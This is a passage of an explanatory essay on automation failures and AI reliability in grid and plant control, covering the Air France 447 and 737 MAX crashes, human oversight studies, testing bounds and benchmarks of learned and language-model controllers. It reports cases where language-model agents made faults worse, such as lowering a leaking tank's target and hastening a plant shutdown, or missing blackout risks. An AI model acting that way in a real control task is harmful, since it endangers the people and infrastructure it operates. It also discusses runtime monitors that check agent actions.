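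France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012. Parts of their account fit into different categories:

| Category | What it covers | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation breaks, loses power or contains a programming error | The iced probes, if we count them as part of the automation |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed but gets bad data, conflicts with another system or meets conditions it was not built for | The autopilot disconnected because of inconsistent readings |
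| Interaction breakdown | The automation misleads operators or hides what it is doing | The stall warning stopped at very low speeds and came back when the pilot lowered the nose |
| Human or organisational slip | People misunderstand the automation or lack training | The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed |

The stall warning may have been the most misleading of these. The computers ignored airspeed readings below a certain value, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was flying far too slowly. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it raised the speed enough to bring the warning back.

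Estimates of how well people recover from automation failures depend on what counts as one. If losing the autopilot counts, this was an automation failure from which the crew did not recover, but if only a fault inside the autopilot counts, nothing failed except the probes and the pilots. If crews recovered from nine of ten internal autopilot faults and six of ten disconnections caused by bad sensor data, the recovery rate would be 90% under the narrow definition and 75% with both kinds counted.

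Wickens lists the Air France crash among disasters in which people could not cope with an automation failure. This is consistent with his group's criticism of the nuclear experiment only if losing the autopilot counts as an automation failure whatever the cause. That is a reasonable position, because the pilots suddenly had to do the autopilot's job, whereas the nuclear crews' main problem was a stuck valve, not the loss of the procedure system. But it means that a fault outside the automation can be a fair test of the lumberjack effect if it forces people to take over.

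Van Paassen (2024) proposed four classes instead of three and argued that operators regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation, whatever caused it. Cases are also hard to sort by cause. Jamieson and Skraaning's systemic class includes faulty sensors, but they later classified an accident involving iced airspeed instruments as an elementary failure.

The label also influences whom investigators blame. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warns that "automation failure" directs attention to how engineers developed and tested a system, while "human performance" directs it to the operator and their training. Neither label prompts questions about what managers and regulators already knew. She would allow a case to have several labels at once, so that everyone responsible for part of it has to work on the problem together. For Air France 447,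 those people would have included the makers of the probes, the designers of the stall warning and the planners of the pilots' training.

### Endsley's criticism and the rejoinder

Endsley joined the dispute in 2024. Unlike Wickens, she accepted the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure, but she agreed with most of his other objections and added some. All four runs involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. They answered the questions about situation awareness at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. She also thought that a procedure with no competing tasks was unlikely to put anyone out of the loop.

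She also argued that a few experiments without the lumberjack effect don't disprove it, because more automation makes poor recoveries more likely but not certain. She noted that some of the realistic studies Jamieson and Skraaning relied on had results in the direction the model predicts, though they weren't statistically significant. In one, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than without it. She cited a review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she attributed to poor situation awareness or being out of the loop.

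Such a review shows that the problem occurs among professionals. It can't show that the problem becomes more common with more automation, because it leaves out the flights on which crews recovered.

Endsley objected that the taxonomy mixed causes with effects and blamed operators too much. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the kinds of failure it distinguishes. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted this last point and said they were running experiments to find out whether people do.

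They rejected most of Endsley's other criticisms. They replied that the crews had not simply learned a trick, because some never worked out that they should close the second valve and others were slow to do it again in a later run. The crews also had several problems to deal with at once, so it was wrong to say that nothing competed for their attention. Finally, they thought Endsley was making the model too easy to defend, and that its supporters should either be able to demonstrate it in realistic conditions, if it applies to all automation, or say which tasks or displays it applies to.

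Jamieson and Skraaning are right to ask for a more specific prediction, but this experiment could not settle the matter, as their critics point out. The lumberjack effect is well supported in simple laboratory tasks but not yet proven in control rooms. Any prediction of how grid dispatchers will behave based on it is therefore only a reasonable guess.

### What a fair test would need

A better experiment would use licensed operators doing several tasks in a realistic simulator, with at least two degrees of automation. The researchers would measure how well operators did routine work and responded to a failure, and check what they knew while the failure was developing. In some runs the automation itself would fail, and in others a sensor would feed it bad data.

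Surprise is the hardest condition to meet. Researchers can properly surprise each crew only once, so they need a separate group of crews for each version, whereas the nuclear experiment had the same crews try every version. Suppose that 80% of crews recover with the simpler version and 60% with the more automated one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 82 crews per version, or nearly 500 operators in total if each crew has three. Measuring recovery times as well as whether crews recover would reduce the number of crews needed, but probably not to eight.

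No single laboratory is likely to recruit that many. But nuclear plants and airlines already train their staff on simulators, so several of them could add the same unannounced failure to their normal sessions and pool the results. Staff might warn their colleagues, who would then expect the failure.

*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a smaller simulator for testing how individual operators handle systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other, and for testing ways to help them. Testing operators one at a time should make it easier to recruit enough of them, but it leaves out colleagues who might notice what one person misses.

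### Professionals given wrong advice

Most AI in utilities gives advice, and it typically fails by recommending something plausible but wrong. Wickens reports a study of this kind of failure in which a program advised 48 people who had worked in air traffic control on how to keep aircraft apart. The advice was perfect until, without warning, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on that first failure than when the advice was correct. The drop was much smaller for those who also had a display of the aircraft's heights, which let them check the advice against the traffic. The study did not compare this failure with that of a less automated aid, so it does not show whether more automation makes the harm from wrong advice worse.

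People may find it particularly hard to correct a machine they regard as intelligent. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which teams of three operated a simulated drone that took reconnaissance photographs. One member of each team secretly worked with the experimenters and played an AI that sometimes misunderstood requests. The other two worked around failed displays by passing each other the missing information. But when the supposed AI failed, they could only repeat their request, and they often gave up and went on without the photograph. Some blamed themselves because they were new to the task and assumed that the AI knew better, an assumption a junior dispatcher might also make.

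Recent experiments on professionals come mainly from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group whose advice was unaltered. The course evidently didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the study had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether doctors who sometimes get wrong advice do worse than doctors who get none. The doctors also had no real patients to examine, a limitation similar to testing grid dispatchers on paper.

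A person who checks a machine can also make things worse by overruling it when it is right. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on people working with AI, reports that on decision tasks the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, $d$ the probability that the person corrects a wrong one and $f$ the probability that he spoils a right one. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

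$$e \times d > (1 - e) \times f.$$

Suppose a person checks the machine's decisions and corrects half of its errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, he does more good than harm as long as he wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6% of its correct decisions. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A checker who wrongly changed 2% would have been useful with the old machine, but with the new one he would raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%.

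The formula counts all errors equally, but on a grid some do more harm than others. A dispatcher who distrusts a correct forecast and keeps an extra power station running wastes some fuel, while one who accepts a wrong forecast on the hottest day of the year may not have enough power. It can therefore make sense to keep a checker who increases the number of errors, if the errors he prevents are much more harmful than the ones he makes. To know whether its dispatchers meet that condition, a utility has to measure both $d$ and $f$.

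A utility could test whether dispatchers notice errors by occasionally inserting a false recommendation and recording whether anyone objects, just as airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. This would also give dispatchers regular practice at finding errors, and the 1993 experiment suggests that people watch more carefully when a machine's reliability varies. The utility would need to cancel each false recommendation before anyone acted on it. If the automation opens breakers by itself, the utility could run such tests only on a simulator.

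## Can testing reveal when a learned system will fail?

Dispatchers would have fewer errors to catch if engineers knew beforehand when a learned system would fail. Testing can reveal this for common conditions, but it is much less informative about rare ones. This gap is serious because learned systems tend to fail abruptly outside familiar conditions.

Engineers test ordinary software by comparing what it does with a specification of what it should do. In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that a learned system's specification is only implicit in its training data. No practical data set covers everything that can happen, so they expect such a system to do worse in the field than in tests, but it is much harder to know how much worse.

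### A forecast in a heatwave

In a hypothetical example, a utility trains a neural network to forecast demand from ten years of records, in which the temperature never rose above 38°C and demand never exceeded 10,000 megawatts. The engineers train five versions of the network, each from different random starting numbers, and test them on a summer left out of the training data. Each version misses actual demand by about 2% on average, so they install one of them. Three years later, the utility faces a heatwave hotter and longer than any in the records.

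| Day of heatwave | Temperature | Forecast (MW) | Actual demand (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37°C | 9,800 | 10,100 | 300 |
| 2 | 41°C | 10,200 | 10,900 | 700 |
| 4 | 43°C | 9,900 | 11,500 | 1,600 |

On day 1 the temperature is within the recorded range, but customers have bought air conditioners since the records ended, so the same heat produces more demand. The error is only 3%, and nobody worries about it.

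On day 2 the temperature is above anything in the training data. A network's forecast at that temperature depends on the curve its training happened to produce, and this network's curve levels off. The other four versions would have forecast between 10,000 and 11,500 megawatts. They had all scored the same because no day in the test was hot enough to reveal their differences.

On day 4, the forecast fails because the network relies on a shortcut. In the records, every heatwave had ended by its fourth day with a thunderstorm that weather forecasts often missed, so the network had learned to lower its demand forecast on the fourth hot day. This improved its score in training and in the test. But it was the storms that had reduced demand, and this time no storm comes. Buildings have been absorbing heat for three days, and the air conditioners run harder than ever. The forecast is too low by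 14% of demand, seven times the usual error. A dispatcher with 1,200 megawatts in reserve would be 400 megawatts short.

Real forecasting models also do worse in extreme weather. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) reports on a standard neural network whose forecast ranges should have contained actual demand 90% of the time. During heatwaves they did so only 64.7% of the time, which would lead operators to keep too little power in reserve.

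Another model forecasts a building's electricity use partly by looking up similar past episodes. In August 2019 one building's use dropped suddenly and stayed low. The model retrieved episodes in which use had recovered, and it wrongly forecast a recovery. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) explains that the developers had chosen the model's settings using data without any such episode. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model fails.

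Collecting more data helps only slowly because extreme days are rare. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) separates extreme days from normal ones with a threshold of three standard deviations. If demand followed a bell curve, about one day a year would fall beyond that threshold, so ten years of records would contain about ten examples.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

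$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a utility therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years of continuous running. One failure during the test raises this to about 47,000 hours. Ten utilities could test the same system together in about four months, but if they all go through the same heatwave, their results during it aren't independent.

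Updates make this harder. Retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours starts again. A utility that retrains every month never has more than about 730 hours on the current version. Even without a failure, those hours can only rule out a failure rate above about one every ten days. Engineers can run the new version on old data, and a good history is some reason for confidence, but they have no formula for how much of the old evidence still applies. With fixed rules, they can sometimes show that changing one instruction leaves the others unaffected. The utility could also stop retraining, but then conditions would drift away from those in which it tested the network.

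The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. A test lasting three and a half years has about a 70% chance of missing a once-in-a-decade heatwave. If the system's errors persist through a heatwave, all the hours of that heatwave count as roughly one trial. To show that the system fails in fewer than one heatwave in 20, the utility would need about 60 heatwaves without a failure, which would take 60 years at one heatwave a year.

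Infrastructure companies also have less freedom to test than researchers do. Thapa and colleagues observe that research on AI security often assumes offline tests and models that researchers can inspect. But the companies have to keep their services running, get only short windows for testing and often depend on a vendor's model they can't inspect.

### High ability and uneven reliability

A more capable model might handle a heatwave its developers never prepared it for. General-purpose models have improved very quickly, but they can be highly capable without being equally reliable.

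The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of success is 16 hours or more. For an 80% chance, the length was only about 3 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

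A control room needs a success rate far above 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and a curve of that kind through these two points would give a 99% success rate on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the range where the curve should be trusted, but it suggests how quickly the achievable task length falls as the required reliability rises.

Results can also depend heavily on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. A utility that tests a model inside one program and runs it inside another has therefore tested a different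 system from the one it uses.

Neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3 measure control of infrastructure. A model could do well on both and run a grid badly, or the reverse.

### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Simulated grids provide more direct evidence. Many of the controllers researchers test on them use reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions in a simulator and training makes it more likely to choose those that score well.

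*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a set of such tests, designed with grid operators from France, Germany and Britain. A controller has to keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, by reconnecting lines or changing the output of power stations. On a grid with 14 substations, the best survival rate was 0.99, or nearly the whole month. On a grid with 36 substations where lines also failed without warning, the best was 0.29, or about nine days. Because the second grid was both larger and less predictable, we can't tell which difference lowered the survival rate more. The task is also hard for people. A single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations, and human operators choose among them largely from past practice.

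In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a learned controller on the same grid, changing only the operating conditions. The controller lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal operation, but only 50 when Malik disconnected a line. This evidence is weak because the paper still contains placeholder text, and because the same type of controller survived all 200 steps without help on a much larger grid, which doesn't fit Malik's claim that such controllers are inadequate.

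### Language models as grid engineers

Developers are also testing language-model agents on the work of grid engineers. These agents can do most of a job well but miss the most dangerous part.

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes four agents that performed three planning tasks well overall. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed every failure that would leave the grid with no workable way to meet demand, which often means a possible blackout. In one task the agents put cost ahead of workability because the prompt mentioned cost first, whereas a power engineer would know to worry about a blackout first.

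In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a standard test grid. An agent could run an exact check on only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before reporting the 20 it considered worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the true worst 20, while a simple rule that checked the pairs of lines carrying the most power found 52%.

GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent. The researchers repeated the test with eight slightly different patterns of supply and demand, and GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the rule. GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule by following its ranking, which the agents had as one of their tools. A newer model might do so, but an engineer would need several tests to find out, because a single good result is weak evidence about a system that varies this much.

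Problems involving several pieces of equipment seem particularly hard. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several, often after retrieving the right evidence.

Other results are better. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one of six language models succeeded every time at fixing violations of a simulated grid's operating limits, on every type of network tested. In the case studies in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), serious failures occurred only when a language model worked out the answer by itself. When it passed the calculation to a conventional solver, it did not alter the solver's numbers. On busy days at a charging site for electric cars, the solver left about 28 kilowatt-hours of demand unmet, the best possible result. Language models working alone left more than 200 kilowatt-hours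 unmet and exceeded the site's power limit.

### Twenty faults in a chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested what happens when agents act during a fault. The researchers simulated an acetone plant and put it through 20 scenarios with up to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The agents could start spare pumps and change the plant's targets, but they could not override its safety systems. The researchers also tried several ways of checking an agent's proposal before carrying it out.

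| Language model | No check | Second opinion from the same model | Simulation of the next 30 minutes | Rule-based checks | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding as often as every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding when something new happens | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

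The numbers are plant stops out of 20. Every combination did better than leaving the plant alone, and most prevented more than half of the stops, so the experiment is as much evidence for automation as against it. But an agent can also make a fault worse. When a tank began to leak, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level, and the plant drained the tank even faster. The leak started 10 minutes into the run, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes, instead of about 46 without an agent. A person would have had about 13 minutes to step in instead of 36.

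Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In further trials on scenarios where the agent had failed, GPT-5 nano and a larger model sometimes kept proposing actions that drew liquid from an already draining tank, even though they had the relevant readings.

The models were small, and each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The researchers also paused the plant while the agents were thinking. This matters because the slowest combination averaged almost seven minutes per decision, and one pump failure stopped the plant in about seven minutes. Most importantly, the true faults all came from a catalogue the agents could consult. The experiment tested new combinations of known faults, so it provides little evidence about faults nobody has listed.

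### People and fixed rules are brittle too

Supporters of learned systems can fairly reply that the alternatives also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 2003, fixed-rule relays responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit and helped spread the blackout. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) compares a learned controller with two fixed-rule ones after simulated short circuits. One of the fixed-rule controllers never stabilised the grid. The other always did, but took 43 seconds on average, while the learned controller took less than 3 seconds for the simpler faults. The developers also followed good practice by testing the learned controller on three faults kept out of its training. But these seem to have been new examples of a familiar kind of fault, only slightly different from those in training.

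In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that neither AI nor people are enough alone in a crisis that goes beyond the AI's training, because stress and too much information also impair human judgement. They still think people are better than AI at interpreting a new situation and reframing the problem.

In the invented heatwave, the dispatcher has never seen 43°C either. An old rule that added 200 megawatts for each extra degree would have forecast about 11,000 megawatts on day 4, 500 too low instead of 1,600. But the rule would probably do worse on ordinary days, and it would have forecast too much if every air conditioner had already been running at full power at 40°C.

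Brittleness alone therefore doesn't justify rejecting a learned system. The utility needs to know which option does the least harm in the same bad conditions, but most of these experiments don't compare the AI with a trained operator. Mylonas and colleagues did compare language models with a simple rule, and the rule beat every model they tried.

### Simulation, monitors and operating limits

Engineers can simulate conditions that are missing from the records. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes a learned weather model that generated many alternative versions of that summer. Some of the simulated heatwaves were hotter than the real ones, and over nearly a third of the world's land they were well outside the range of traditional forecasts. A utility could feed such weather to its five networks and discover before the summer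 that their predictions disagree.

The simulated weather would not show which network is right, because that depends on how customers behave at 43°C. Someone has to assume how they will behave, and the test is only as reliable as that assumption. Simulators of equipment have the same weakness. Vyas and Mercangöz checked proposals with a simulator that exactly matched the plant, but no real company has such a simulator.

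A runtime monitor checks a system while it is working, and one kind detects unfamiliar conditions. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* proposes a model whose forecast range widens when the weather is unlike its training data. It was the only model in the comparison that met the 90% target in both heatwaves and cold snaps. A wider range is a signal for the dispatcher to keep more in reserve, but it doesn't make the forecast better. Monitors also miss changes that don't appear in their data. A monitor that compared the temperature with past records would have raised an alarm on day 2 of the heatwave, but not on day 1, when the temperature was normal and the customers had changed.

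Another kind of monitor checks each action before it takes effect. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for language models in process plants. The model only proposes actions, and separate software approves or rejects each one. Malik's monitor simulated each action one step ahead and blocked any that would overload a line. After forced outages, this raised the learned controller's average survival from 50 steps to 158. But the most heavily loaded line still peaked at 14% over its limit on average. An outage can overload a line by itself, and blocking a bad action does not relieve that overload.

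Engineers can also restrict where a system may operate. The utility might use its network only below 38°C and switch to a simpler method above that. This makes the 3/*n* bound more useful, because the system then runs only in conditions like those the utility has tested. Thapa and colleagues recommend also limiting what an AI system can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. Sharma and Pursiainen would vary these limits by task. They would let machines balance loads within milliseconds on their own, require human approval to restore service after a failure, and leave people in command during a crisis.

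A limit covers only the conditions that engineers thought to include. If the heatwave had stayed at 37°C, a temperature limit would not have caught the network's mistaken assumption about the fourth day. A driverless taxi company can keep its cars off snowy roads, but a utility can't refuse to serve its customers in a heatwave. With a limit of 38°C, the dispatchers would have had to stop using the network on day 2 and prepare without it for the highest demand the utility had ever faced.

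## Does understanding the system's reasoning help operators control it?

Dispatchers can use a temperature limit to decide when to stop using a forecasting program, but they also have to follow what a system is doing while it runs. Suppose a program that controls power stations has just reduced one station's output. The dispatcher may not know why it did this, whether it will do it again in five minutes, or whether it is still controlling the station or has returned control to him.

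Opacity is the difficulty of telling why a system did something or what it will do next. Pilots were already struggling to tell what their automation was doing and would do next when all of it followed fixed rules. Even so, people usually discuss opacity as a problem of AI and propose explanations as the remedy.

### Surprised by the autopilot

An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route. It has many modes, which determine what targets it follows, and it sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot. For example, if a pilot sets a fixed rate of descent and the speed then leaves the permitted range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of descent can change sharply. A pilot who doesn't notice the change has mode confusion, which means he thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and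 Charles Billings called the result an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they did expect.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. The airline sent the survey to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and almost half said it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are probably too high.

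One crew reported that they had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't update the figure in the computer. When the time came to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer sent the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

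Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 of them with experience of the aircraft and six finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks well. Just before take-off, each had to describe how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which otherwise pushes the engines back up to take-off power below 64 knots. Only five could name both mode indications they should see during the take-off run. The pilots only described the procedure, and some might have noticed the throttles moving and held them back if they had performed it. Still, their skill at routine tasks did not mean they could predict what the system would do in an emergency.

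### A function the pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how opaque a simple rule can be. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it handle like the older models, partly so that their pilots could switch to it without simulator training. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), it activated when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. An engineer could read the whole rule in a minute. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

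Indonesia's transport safety investigators report in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall at take-off, and kept shaking until the aircraft landed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch, but MCAS could push again five seconds after they released it.

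A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. He later switched it back on, but the nose dropped again, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He didn't report that the column had shaken or that he had cut the power to the motor. The engineer in Jakarta therefore cleaned the lines that measure air pressure, tested them and released the aircraft for flight.

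A different crew took off in the aircraft the next morning with 189 people on board. The control column started to shake again, and MCAS activated soon after the flaps came up. The crew extended the flaps for a while and then retracted them. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes. The captain kept countering them with the switch and roughly held his altitude. Meanwhile, the first officer read out the unreliable airspeed checklist, which had taken him about a minute to find. It did not include cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. Air traffic control did not regard a flight control problem as an emergency and gave the crew eight heading changes.

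The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much he had been using the switch. The first officer used it too little, and soon even a pull of 103 pounds (47 kilograms) on the column could not hold the nose up. About a minute after the handover the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

### Three seconds to react

Boeing had followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight within three seconds. That was reasonable for their first reaction to the nose going down, and on both flights the captain began to pull back within about that time. But the assumption was badly wrong for how long pilots would need to work out what was pushing the nose down. One crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem well enough to stop it, and the other never did.

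Boeing had tested that assumption on a less severe fault. In the original design, each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which meant that two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard never included the larger movement, repeated activations or the alarms that a bad sensor would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

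Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major" in normal flight rather than "hazardous", the next category up, which allows no more than one failure per 10 million flight hours. KNKT estimated that these sensors had failed about once per million hours on the MAX, but based this on only one failure. The 737 fleet as a whole had recorded 25 early stall warnings, mostly caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million hours. That is roughly one per 10 million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. The sensor may have been nearly reliable enough, and the more serious criticism is that a single bad reading could start the whole sequence.

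The pilots could not have known this. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked in the background and pilots were not expected to encounter it. The US regulator agreed. The cockpit should also have displayed a message when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air hadn't bought. Boeing knew about the mistake but decided the fix could wait for the next software update.

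Without that information, MCAS was hard to recognise. The pilots had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but that normally moves without stopping, whereas MCAS stopped and started. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had designed this not to work while MCAS was active. The cockpit also did not show the sensor's readings. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching them would have concluded that the sensor was broken, because an aircraft can't be stalling while it accelerates and climbs normally.

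KNKT also criticised the maintenance, the incomplete report from the previous flight and the accident crew's teamwork. The first officer's training records showed earlier difficulty handling the aircraft. Better information would have improved this crew's chances, though it might not have saved them.

The second accident bears on how much it helps to tell pilots about a function. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had failed just after take-off, according to ENA (2022), the Ethiopian news agency. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US investigators, the NTSB, objected that four months before the crash Boeing had sent information about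 MCAS to every airline flying the MAX. They also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of the electric switch and poor control of engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*.

Knowing that MCAS existed was evidently not enough. This crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The new rule has five conditions instead of three, but pilots should rarely need to know it.

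### What an explanation can reveal

The rule in MCAS was short enough to print on a card in the cockpit, whereas the forecasting network in the heatwave example has no such rule. Engineers can list all its internal numbers, but they have to run it to find out what it will forecast, and each run covers only one set of weather conditions. To learn what it would forecast in a heatwave, a dispatcher would have to run it on many possible heatwaves, then do so again after the next retraining.

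Engineers can instead ask how much each input contributed to one forecast. On the fourth day of the heatwave the network forecast 9,900 megawatts, and demand turned out to be 11,500. Suppose the dispatcher had seen this breakdown:

| Contribution to the forecast | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summer demand | 9,300 |
| Temperature of 43°C | +2,100 |
| Fourth hot day in a row | −1,500 |
| Forecast | 9,900 |

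A dispatcher who knows that buildings store heat would object to the third line at once. The explanation would help him because he can check it against something he knows independently. It would not have helped him on day 1, when the error came from air conditioners that customers bought after the records ended. The network had no input for them, so a breakdown of its inputs could not show that they were missing.

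Experiments on explanations give less encouraging results. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians saw which parts of the X-ray it had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, although the highlighted areas could have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

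Explanations recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so explanations might have made the damage slightly worse or undone more than half of it. The experiment does show that explanations did not let clinicians reliably catch a bad model.

People can fail to correct a model's mistakes even when it is simple enough to understand completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not property experts, and a dispatcher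 would know much more about his grid, but the results are a reason not to assume that someone who understands a model will notice when it is wrong.

### Confidence and its limits

A confidence estimate can show the dispatcher which forecasts to check, even though it doesn't explain them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested both confidence estimates and explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Volunteers judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model. When they could see the model's confidence in each case, they followed its advice more often when confidence was high and less often when it was low. Explanations did not have this effect. But the confidence display didn't make the final decisions more accurate, probably because the volunteers had no information that the model lacked,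 and the same cases were difficult for both.

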